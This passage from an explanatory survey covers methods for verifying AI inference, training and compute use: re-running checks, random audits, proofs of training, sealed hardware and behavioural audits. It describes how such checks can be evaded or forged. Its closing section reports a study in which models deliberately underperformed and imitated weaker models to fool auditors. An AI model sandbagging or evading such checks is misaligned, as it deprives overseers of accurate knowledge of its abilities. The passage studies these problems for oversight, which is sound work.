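The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the lab's server took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 requests. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

Later estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that needed a reproducible reply cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its batch-invariant routines as negligible when the model is writing text. These results are compatible, because DeepSeek wrote its routines for its own model, and *LLM-42* notes that fast versions would take a lot of work for each model and type of chip.

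A provider can avoid much of that work by keeping its standard routines and controlling the batches. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, because most standard routines give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape, but it doesn't guarantee the same reply if the batch size changes. *Vosti* (2026) instead formally verifies that a request's result doesn't depend on how the server batches it or splits it up.

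The checker must usually have the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, since a difference in either can change the order in which numbers are added. A hospital comparing several providers is unlikely to have a matching machine for each.

### Checks that allow for rounding

The alternative is to accept small differences and look for larger ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal layer, once for every 32 tokens the model writes. It uses the largest numbers because rounding disturbs small ones more. Each record is 258 bytes, and making it adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

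The checker then feeds the question and the finished reply through the model and compares its own numbers with the record, which is quicker than generating the reply. In the tests, the rough size of at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed between honest runs on different GPUs and software, and the limit for passing was 38. When the provider secretly told the model to praise tacos in every reply, at least 67 differed. TOPLOC made no mistakes in tests with different models, altered prompts and two number formats, but 8-bit arithmetic, a common way to save money, left only a small margin.

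A provider can also get around TOPLOC by having a small model write the reply, then running the large model over the finished text once to produce a valid record. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a record shows only that the large model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. The paper also notes that models often read text three to five times faster than they write it, so this trick could save a provider a lot of money.

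Token-DiFR checks which tokens (words or pieces of words) the provider chose. When a chat service chooses tokens at random, its random numbers come from a starting number called a seed. If the provider and the checker run the same model with the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token, and in practice more than 98% of tokens matched. When they differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token fell short of the one it should have picked, and averages these gaps over many tokens. If a small model had written the reply, too many of its choices would be wrong.

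Token-DiFR almost perfectly distinguished an unaltered model from one with its weights rounded to 4 bits after 300 tokens, about the length of a short reply. Detecting a subtler change, rounding the values the model stores about earlier text to 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, when Karvonen and colleagues allowed for normal differences between two types of GPU, the basic test could no longer reliably detect a provider that made the model's output slightly more random than agreed.

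The method can also catch mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions and went undetected for weeks. However, the method requires the provider to let users set the seed. Without that, users can still test a public model by asking for the highest-scoring token every time, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests.

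A hospital without the weights can still use statistics to check which model it is being served. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sends five test questions 50 times each and compares the spread of answers with the advertised model's usual spread. It tested all 240 swaps among 16 models, and the replies clearly distinguished the swaps from honest service. The tests covered only providers that swapped the model for every request.

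### Checking a random sample

Nobody needs to re-run every request to catch a provider that cheats regularly. Suppose a provider cheats on a fraction *f* of its requests and a checker picks a fraction *s* of them at random. The chance that any one request is both dishonest and checked is *f* × *s*, so the chance that it gives nothing away is 1 − *fs*. For *n* requests, the chance that none of them gives the provider away is (1 − *fs*)ⁿ. The chance of catching the provider at least once is therefore

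1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ.

If the provider cheats on 1% of requests and the checker examines 0.1%, then *fs* is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 requests, the checker examines about 100 and has a 63% chance of catching the provider. Over a million requests, it examines about 1,000 and the chance rises to about 99.995%.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The provider can't tell which requests the checker will pick until it has answered them.
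- The checker picks each request independently.
- The provider keeps cheating at the same rate.
- A check always exposes a dishonest reply and never accuses an honest provider.

The formula also applies only when cheating is regular. If an attacker tampers only with the warfarin reply, the checker has a 0.1% chance of picking it.

Checking a sample of requests can catch a cheating provider even if each check usually misses a dishonest reply. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, suppose that a provider cheats on 10% of requests and that each check exposes a dishonest reply only 1% of the time. About 3,000 checks would still give a 95% chance of catching the provider. That number doesn't grow with traffic, so it is a negligible share of requests for a service that handles billions a day.

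False alarms need more care, because a test that wrongly flags one honest reply in a hundred would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 checks. Guo and colleagues estimate that their test flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest replies, and they allow a provider up to three flagged replies a day. An honest provider would then fail on less than one day in ten million. If each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a dishonest provider, that provider would fail on at least 30% of days, and its chance of lasting a month would be below one in 40,000. However, they extrapolated the false-alarm rate from only thousands of requests, none of which produced a false alarm.

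In Guo and colleagues' system, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself after receiving the reply. By then the provider has committed to the scores behind each token, and it must prove how far they are from the scores the advertised model should give. The test caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of replies from models secretly run in 8-bit arithmetic, and at least 42% of replies from a smaller model. The extra record-keeping slowed the provider by 1% at most. Guo and colleagues describe the system as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype ran the proofs inside a sealed area of an Intel processor. A cryptographic proof could replace the sealed area, but it would be slower.

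### Checking part of a computation

A verifier can also take its sample from within a single reply. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to the model's weights and to every intermediate number it computes for a request. The check then works backwards through the model:

1. The verifier picks one of the output numbers at random.
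2. The provider reveals that number, the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The verifier recalculates the output number and rejects the reply if it doesn't match.
4. The verifier picks one of the numbers from the previous layer and repeats the process until it reaches the user's input.

Checking single numbers at random would be simpler but less effective. In the experiments, two different models usually diverged only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably not distinguish them. Following a path also ties the output to the user's question.

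The provider can produce this evidence in milliseconds, but the check is less sound than a full proof. Anchuri and colleagues argue only that it catches a provider that ran a substantially different model, and their experiments with Llama-2-7B support this. It may be very unlikely to catch a provider that tampers with a language model's output in other ways, a problem they leave open. The check also reveals some of the weights, which a company with a secret model would dislike.

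*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to hide the check inside the user's prompt. The fastest version splits the prompt between two servers so that neither can read it alone. The user inserts three extra tokens at random places, already knowing what scores the advertised model should give for them. These tokens and the real prompt can't influence each other. A server running a cheaper model would get the scores wrong, and it can't tell which tokens are the test.

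The scores are very sensitive to changes in the model. Honest runs differed by at most 11 on the distance measure that Pal and colleagues used, while a single step of further training moved the scores by at least 471. But a server might skip part of the work undetected. With 100 real tokens and three test tokens, a server that ignores one token at random has a 97% chance of avoiding all three test tokens.

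A second version therefore adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the whole prompt and checks for that pattern in the result for every token. A server that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. But the user's software reads the pattern correctly for each token only about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest server would pass on every token of a short, 128-token prompt only about 28% of the time, so a practical version would have to allow some mismatches.

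This version took about 22 seconds per token with a model of 7 billion weights. That was roughly 15 times faster than zkLLM, an older cryptographic system, but far too slow for a chat service. The check also fails if the two servers collude. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, also assume that two servers don't collude, but report a protocol 11 to 14 times faster than the private-inference system that Pal and colleagues used. The protocol adds no work for the servers beyond running the model, so this assumption may become the bigger obstacle.

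### Settling a dispute by halving

If two providers run the same computation and disagree about the result, a referee can find out which is wrong without repeating it all. Both providers commit to the state of the computation after every step. Suppose there are eight steps:

1. The referee compares the two states after step 4. They match, so the providers first disagree somewhere in steps 5 to 8.
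2. It compares the states after step 6. They differ, so the disagreement starts at step 5 or 6.
3. It compares the states after step 5. They match, so the disagreement starts at step 6.

The referee then carries out step 6 itself, starting from the state that both providers accept, and sees which provider got it wrong. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a dispute over a billion steps takes about 30 rounds (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), and the referee still carries out only one step.

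*Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak referee with competing provers to work by Feige and colleagues in the 1980s. Some cryptocurrency networks now rely on a version in which a result stands unless somebody challenges it.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. Its referee narrows the dispute to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The providers do most of the computing, because at least two of them have to run the whole model. A company is unlikely to give secret weights to a second provider for this purpose.

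Rounding is a bigger problem here than in the earlier checks. Two honest providers using different GPUs may disagree at the first addition, and the referee would rule against one of them. Verde therefore includes routines that add numbers in the same order on different GPUs. On Nvidia's A100 chips, these made Llama models 58% to 98% slower. *TAO* (2025) keeps the normal routines and has the referee accept any result within the rounding error expected for that operation. This avoids the slowdown but lets a dishonest provider alter numbers within that margin.

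The method needs at least one honest party that runs the computation. If both providers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the referee checks nothing. This could happen without a conspiracy, for example if both rent machines in the same faulty data centre. In systems where a result stands unless somebody objects, an honest challenger has to re-run the computation in time to object. Most of these re-runs will find no error, so somebody has to pay for them.

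Adding more parties makes it more likely that one of them is honest, but it also makes disputes longer. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a simple extension in which each search eliminates at least one party. An honest challenger facing a hundred dishonest ones might have to go through a hundred searches. An attacker who can join under many names could wear the challenger down this way.

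### Sealed hardware

All these methods repeat or record some of the computation. A *trusted execution environment* instead runs the model in a sealed area of a chip, whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. A user relies on it in three stages:

1. **Measurement.** The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint can cover the model's weights too.
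2. **Attestation.** The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
3. **Key release.** If they match, the user's device encrypts the question so that only the sealed area can read it. A company can release the key to its secret weights in the same way.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses this approach for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the fingerprint of each software release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and makes the software available to outside researchers. The phone sends requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in the log. To run a version that secretly copied people's questions, Apple would have to list it in the log, where researchers could find it, or defeat its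 own hardware's security.

Sealed hardware has much lower overhead than a cryptographic proof. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips, but note that many other AI chips lack this feature. Sealed hardware also avoids the problem of rounding differences, because nobody has to reproduce the computation.

However, attestation shows which software is running, not whether that software has bugs. It also depends on the keys inside the chip staying secret, and in 2025 several research groups published physical attacks that defeated leading designs. They attached equipment between the processor and its memory, and some recovered the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer appear to be a sealed one.

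Intel and AMD answered that these products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a company that wants protection from other customers of the same data centre, but less reassuring for a hospital that wants protection from the provider, which owns the building and can open the server. The hospital must therefore trust the chip's manufacturer, everyone who can physically access the machine, and whoever checked the software behind the fingerprint. Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so its users trust one company for most of this.

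Combining methods can reduce the need for that trust. Pal and colleagues suggest that their hidden test tokens could expose a provider that forges an attestation. An auditor could get a similar check by re-running a random sample of requests. A dishonest provider would then have to both break the hardware and produce replies that match the advertised model's.

### How the methods compare

The costs below come from different models and machines, so they show only rough differences in scale.

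| Method | Cost | Strength of the guarantee | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | About 72 times the GPU time of reading the text, for FlashProve | Very strong, for each reply proved | The verifying software and the cryptography |
| Re-running for an identical reply | One more run, plus a slowdown from almost nothing to more than half | Very strong, for each reply checked | A checker with the weights and matching equipment |
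| Re-running with a tolerance | One fast pass through the text | Statistical; can miss small changes | A checker with the weights, and limits based on honest runs |
| Statistical test without the weights | 250 requests | Detects a complete swap of models | The samples of the advertised model's normal answers |
| Random audits with proofs | A slowdown of 1% or less | Catches regular cheating, but probably not a single bad reply | The auditor's disguise, and Intel's hardware in the prototype |
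| Sampled path through the model | Milliseconds per proof | Detects a substantially different model, but not all tampering | The commitment to the weights, and evidence that different models diverge inside |
| Hidden test tokens | About 22 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights | Statistical | Two servers that don't collude, and whoever prepared the expected scores |
| Dispute by halving | At least two full runs | Strong if one party is honest | An honest challenger and the referee |
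| Sealed hardware | A slowdown of about 20% on an H100 | Strong unless somebody breaks the chip or the software has a flaw | The chip's manufacturer, the software's reviewers and everyone with access to the machine |

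## Checking how a model was trained and what computing power was used

The hospital in the warfarin example can now find out, with some overhead, which weights produced the answer to its question, but it still can't check whether the developer left patient records out of the training data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that a fingerprint of a weights file contains no information about how the file was produced.

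With ordinary software, an outsider can recompile the source code and compare the result bit for bit, as Wheeler did. This rarely works for training, because small rounding differences build up over millions of steps. Two faithful runs of the same recipe end with different weights, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone cheated, and the evidence has to come from the original training run.

### What a training transcript contains

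Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the developer runs the model on some examples, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly. Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1, and predicts an output by multiplying the input by that weight. For an input of 2, the correct output is 6, but the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. If the training rule is to add 0.1 × input × shortfall to the weight, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, to 1.8.

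A *training transcript* records enough to repeat steps of the training. It contains the starting weights, the code and its settings, the random seeds, the order of the examples and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The developer also publishes a commitment to the data so that it can't substitute other data later.

The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If the developer had secretly used an example in which 2 should give 10, its next checkpoint would be 2.6, while the verifier's re-run on the declared data would give 1.8. Rounding errors have little time to build up because each re-run starts from a saved checkpoint, and the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the later checkpoint. Re-running a few segments takes a small fraction of the computing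 used for the whole run.

### How researchers forged proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed transcripts of this kind as evidence that a developer had trained a model, since someone who had only stolen the weights would have no transcript. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), the scheme assumed that forging a different transcript for the same weights would be at least as hard as training the model.

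*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged that assumption by showing that a forger can start from the final weights and work backwards. Suppose a thief has stolen the one-weight model after its weight reached 3. The thief invents an earlier checkpoint of 2.9 and looks for an example that would move it to 3. An input of 1 that should give 3.9 works, because the model's output is 1 too low and the weight rises by 0.1. The thief can repeat this to create a record of training that never happened. The search is harder with billions of weights, but each forged step only has to land within the verifier's tolerance. The forger must also be able to alter the training data.

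*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examined forgeries containing updates that no honest training could produce. To save effort, verifiers could re-run mainly the largest updates, so a forger could hide impossible updates among the smaller ones.

Forgery matters to the hospital as well as to the victims of theft. If a transcript that includes patient records and one that omits them both lead to the same weights and pass the check, the verifier can't tell whether the model learned from the records.

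*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests one defence, which is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts. The thief chose 3.9 by working back from a final weight of 3, which nobody can do before training because the final weights are not yet known. This defence is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task and so produces much of its training data during training.

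*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines re-runs of a few training segments with quick tests on every segment. One test looks for suspicious jumps in the weights. Another checks each checkpoint for signs of the data declared just before it, since models briefly memorize their latest examples unusually well. Together, the tests caught every type of forgery published up to then. But the verifier had to see the full training transcript, including the data, and a model that has memorized all its declared data may also have been trained on undeclared data.

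### Newer transcripts

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses that last gap. Its system records fingerprints of the data and the weights at every update and chains the records together, so that nobody can edit one later without breaking the chain. It also re-runs a random 1% of updates during training. A verifier can then check whether the run used a particular piece of text, as the hospital wants to do for patient records. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, split across several chips, training took at most 19% longer.

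If a developer hides undeclared data in 300 updates, re-running a random 1% of all training updates has about a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them. The chance drops to just under 10% if the developer puts all the undeclared data into ten updates. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through their test runs, and the system caught almost every attempt large enough to poison a model.

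The system also relies on a small program on the developer's machine to confirm that the record is genuine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. This protection may be enough for their main purpose, stopping researchers from misreporting their experiments, but a government could probably reverse-engineer the program.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. A committee re-runs random stretches of training and compares the *gradients*, the corrections to the model's weights computed during training, because comparing only the resulting weights can miss a deviation. The size of the difference allowed is based on honest runs on different GPUs. In the paper's tests, an attacker who knew the rule for passing the check and tried to stay within it beat each of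 three earlier methods, including proof-of-learning, in at least one setting, but never beat OVIG.

OVIG added 14.3% to the computation. It tries to detect only those departures from the declared training that show up in the gradients. Most of the committee must be honest, and its members must see the training data, so OVIG wouldn't suit a hospital training a model on its own patient records.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

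A zkSNARK, the kind of proof FlashProve makes for a model's replies, could in principle keep the data private. According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), existing proofs of training show that somebody obtained the final model by following the stated procedure, starting from committed data and a random seed. Proving this takes far more work than proving a reply, because each training step includes running the model forwards, working backwards to find the corrections and updating the weights, and a long run has millions of steps.

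*zkDL* (2023) proved each training update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second. Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), builds a proof of a whole training run one step at a time. It needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

The largest model for which the November 2026 review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports a proof of an actual training step has 13 billion weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced that proof for LoRA, a popular shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step on one training example took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 chip, and making the cryptographic commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Anyone could check the proof in under four seconds.

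According to the review, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take one chip about a month, even excluding the commitments. The proof also covers only the add-on, not the training of the 13 billion weights underneath.

Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a complete frontier training run would multiply the computing needed by roughly 500,000. At that rate, proving a three-month run on the same machines would take about 125,000 years.

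Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think they can avoid most of this by proving only randomly chosen parts:

1. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and model design before training.
2. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while devices on the network cables record what passes between machines.
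3. An auditor picks a step, and the developer repeats it from stored weights.
4. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the repeated values match the published fingerprints and the recorded traffic, and that a random sample of the arithmetic is correct.

The design would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, mostly for making the chips add numbers in a repeatable order. That estimate excludes generating the proofs, and nobody has measured the added cost on a real training run. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres, all of which matter for frontier models.

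Another way to save work is to prove a model's test score instead of how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses test questions, then proves how well the model scores on them. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it proves only the test score, and a model trained on stolen records could earn the same score as one trained on licensed textbooks.

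### Checks between rival states

Governments often want to know how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. A US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that both relied on developers to report their own totals, which is a weak basis for an agreement between rivals.

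Baker and colleagues want to check that developers produced their declared models as claimed, and that those models have the required properties. They split the problem of undeclared computing in two: the owners of known data centres must account for all their use, and nobody may have hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Training transcripts and proofs of training help only to show how developers produced their declared models. To cover everything, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

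| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip ran | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs of activity | Verifiers also need trusted computers on which to re-run work |
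| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

In principle, any one layer could verify an agreement if states built it fully, and the others would serve as backups.

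### Accounting for every chip-hour

A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 30 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If its owner can show that 95% of the chips' time in that period was used for permitted work, the remaining 5% is enough for only a twentieth of the threshold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". Inspectors would test the owner's records by re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

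The owner could cheat by overstating how long its jobs take. If it declares 100 hours for a job that efficient code finishes in 60, it has 40 hours left for secret work. The verifier therefore needs to know how quickly each job could run, and Baker and colleagues list working this out as an open research problem. The owner could also accumulate spare hours over twenty months or combine them across twenty sites.

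Power meters help check whether chips are idle, because an idle chip shouldn't draw much electricity. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that meters added to existing machines can't show which computation the chips are performing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably classify a rival state's computations from power use alone, although temporary access to the code might help.

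Network taps provide more detail. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that inspectors re-run a random sample of recorded work on computers cut off from the outside world, and use zero-knowledge proofs only if they become practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that could do the recording, but so far it is only a schematic design.

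It may be easier to make forbidden training impractical than to identify every computing job. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's replies, since 1,000 tokens take up only a few kilobytes. They could not carry the corrections to a model's weights that groups exchange when training it jointly, unless developers found a way to compress those corrections enormously. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set takes up about 200 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* similarly proposes protocols to check for a property that ordinary use of a model has and frontier training necessarily lacks.

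Reinforcement learning makes such limits harder to set because much of it consists of generating text. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests adding other measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author guesses that these might take about a year to put in place, and that developers would need at least another year to work around them.

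### Chips that report on themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor". Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor. These processors on many machines could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, without revealing the exact number. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and could also destroy the AI chip.

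This relies on hardware that its owner can't break into, as does the attestation that sealed chips already offer, but here the owner may be a state. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open so that rivals can inspect it, and the countries involved to monitor the hardware's manufacture.

The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. For example, it could disable the AI chip unless the owner installed an update every three months. Whoever controlled the updates would have power over a country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

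Even a perfectly sealed processor can monitor only computation. A chip that predicts the shape of a protein can't detect whether a laboratory will use the result in a vaccine or a weapon. Military systems pose a similar difficulty. Petrie and colleagues would like a drone's chip to confirm what restrictions the drone operates under, but they acknowledge that it would be very hard to stop the owner from swapping the chip during a war. They also say that testing models trained to hide their abilities is a very difficult open problem.

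### Looking for undeclared computing

All these methods examine computers that the verifier knows about, so somebody must also show that no large collection of chips was left off the declaration.

The supply of chips is the best starting point for checking computing power. According to the UN board, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Next Web (2026) reports that a UN panel found the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between those two countries would cover most of that computing power.

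Suppose sales records show that 100,000 chips entered a country, but inspectors find only 92,000. The other 8,000 may have broken, or somebody may have resold or hidden them. If they still work, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five weeks at the rate given earlier. This check requires good records of chips sold before the agreement. Smugglers will also try to keep chips out of the records.

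Electricity use is a weaker clue. In standard servers, 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about ten megawatts, but many factories and ordinary data centres draw as much. The owner could also split the chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that many sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, and they consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

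Inspectors can count chips, then install cameras to check that none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible today but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Nuclear inspectors also sample the surroundings, because work with uranium leaves particles behind. Computing leaves no comparable residue, so AI inspectors depend more on knowing where to look.

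A server might also be able to check a chip's location by timing its reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. But somebody who extracts the chip's secret key could make another device reply in its place, so existing chips probably need better protection before this check can be relied on.

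Whistleblowers can reveal sites that inspectors would not think to visit. If each of 300 people on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. In practice, a government would choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked, so the chances would be lower and far from independent. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure.

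### How soon these checks could be ready

Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Transcript systems such as Training Witnesses and OVIG work in experiments, but on far smaller runs than frontier runs. The newest AI chips include sealed areas that let two parties run an agreed test without showing each other the model or the questions. However, the UN board doubts these areas would withstand every attack by a state.

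Scher and Thiergart say most of the other mechanisms need years of research. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working demonstration of their training proofs would take about three years, and custom verification chips six to ten. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress.

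The experts the UN board consulted disagreed even more widely. The most optimistic thought that verification hardware fit for use between states could be in large-scale production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought this was impossible. The board suggests starting with audit trails and self-reporting. It also describes a system in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before supplying the chips. Such a system would be technically feasible, but it wouldn't catch a state that used its own hidden chips.

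Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology and some with existing hardware. This conflicts less with the slower timetables than it seems to, because inspectors' access can often replace technology. Foreign inspectors can count chips and watch the doors of a data centre without waiting for chips that can report their own location, but the government has to let them into some of its most sensitive buildings.

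## Audits of a model's behaviour and of its developer

Inspectors can count every chip in a data centre without learning how the models running on them behave. Finding that out requires an *audit*, an examination of a model or its developer by someone other than the developer. The hospital in the warfarin example would want an audit to cover both, because it needs to know how often the model gives dangerous advice and whether the developer would notice if the advice got worse.

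The most common way to examine a model is to ask it many questions and check the answers, but even an honest auditor can learn only a limited amount this way.

### What 10,000 clean tests can establish

Suppose an auditor picks 10,000 questions at random from those that patients really ask, and the model answers all of them safely. If the model fails each question with probability *p*, the chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor works out how high the failure rate could be before a clean run became a 5% fluke:

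(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 makes *np* about 3, and *p* about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

For 10,000 trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a model answering a billion requests would give 300,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. A model that fails once in 100,000 questions would pass the test about 90% of the time, then give about 10,000 dangerous answers in a billion. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion requests, the auditor would need three billion trials without a failure.

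The trials must also be independent. If an auditor writes 100 questions and has an AI rephrase each one 100 times, but the model's mistakes depend on the drug and not on the wording, the 10,000 trials count as only about 100 independent ones, and the bound is 3%. The auditor also has to recognise failures, and a grader who misses half of them doubles the bound. If the developer corrects some failures and the auditor repeats the same questions, a second run without failures is weak evidence that the model will answer new questions correctly.

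The bound no longer applies when real use differs from the test. Suppose the auditor left out misspelled drug names, which appear in 1% of real questions, and the model gives dangerously wrong answers to a tenth of those questions. The model could then pass all 10,000 tests and still fail on at least 1 in 1,000 real questions, more than three times the supposed maximum. A billion requests would produce at least a million dangerous answers.

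Small changes in a task can greatly affect how useful AI is. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures, so a low failure rate on ordinary questions is little protection against them. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

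Nobody can yet replace the sample with a proof that covers every input. An auditor can, however, look at more than the model's answers.

### What more access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the early case for this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, most outside auditors could only send a model questions and read its replies. The paper argued that they also needed the model's internals and information about how the developer had built and tested it. These kinds of access allow different checks:

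| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask questions and read the replies | Rare failures, and the causes of common ones |
| Weights and internals | Calculate which inputs are likely to cause failures, retrain the model, examine its internal activity | Where a behaviour came from |
| Training data | Search for material that could have taught a behaviour | Behaviour that no document describes |
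| Staff and documents | Examine the developer's tests, monitoring and decisions | Anything staff don't know or don't disclose |

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to a question would affect the chance of a harmful reply, then keep changing the question to raise that chance. This usually finds failures much faster than guessing.

The auditor can also retrain the model to see whether it has abilities it hasn't shown. Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team couldn't tell by querying the models, because the underperforming ones imitated weaker models convincingly. Retraining those models on a single correct answer restored their full performance. But retraining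 sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had underperformed deliberately.

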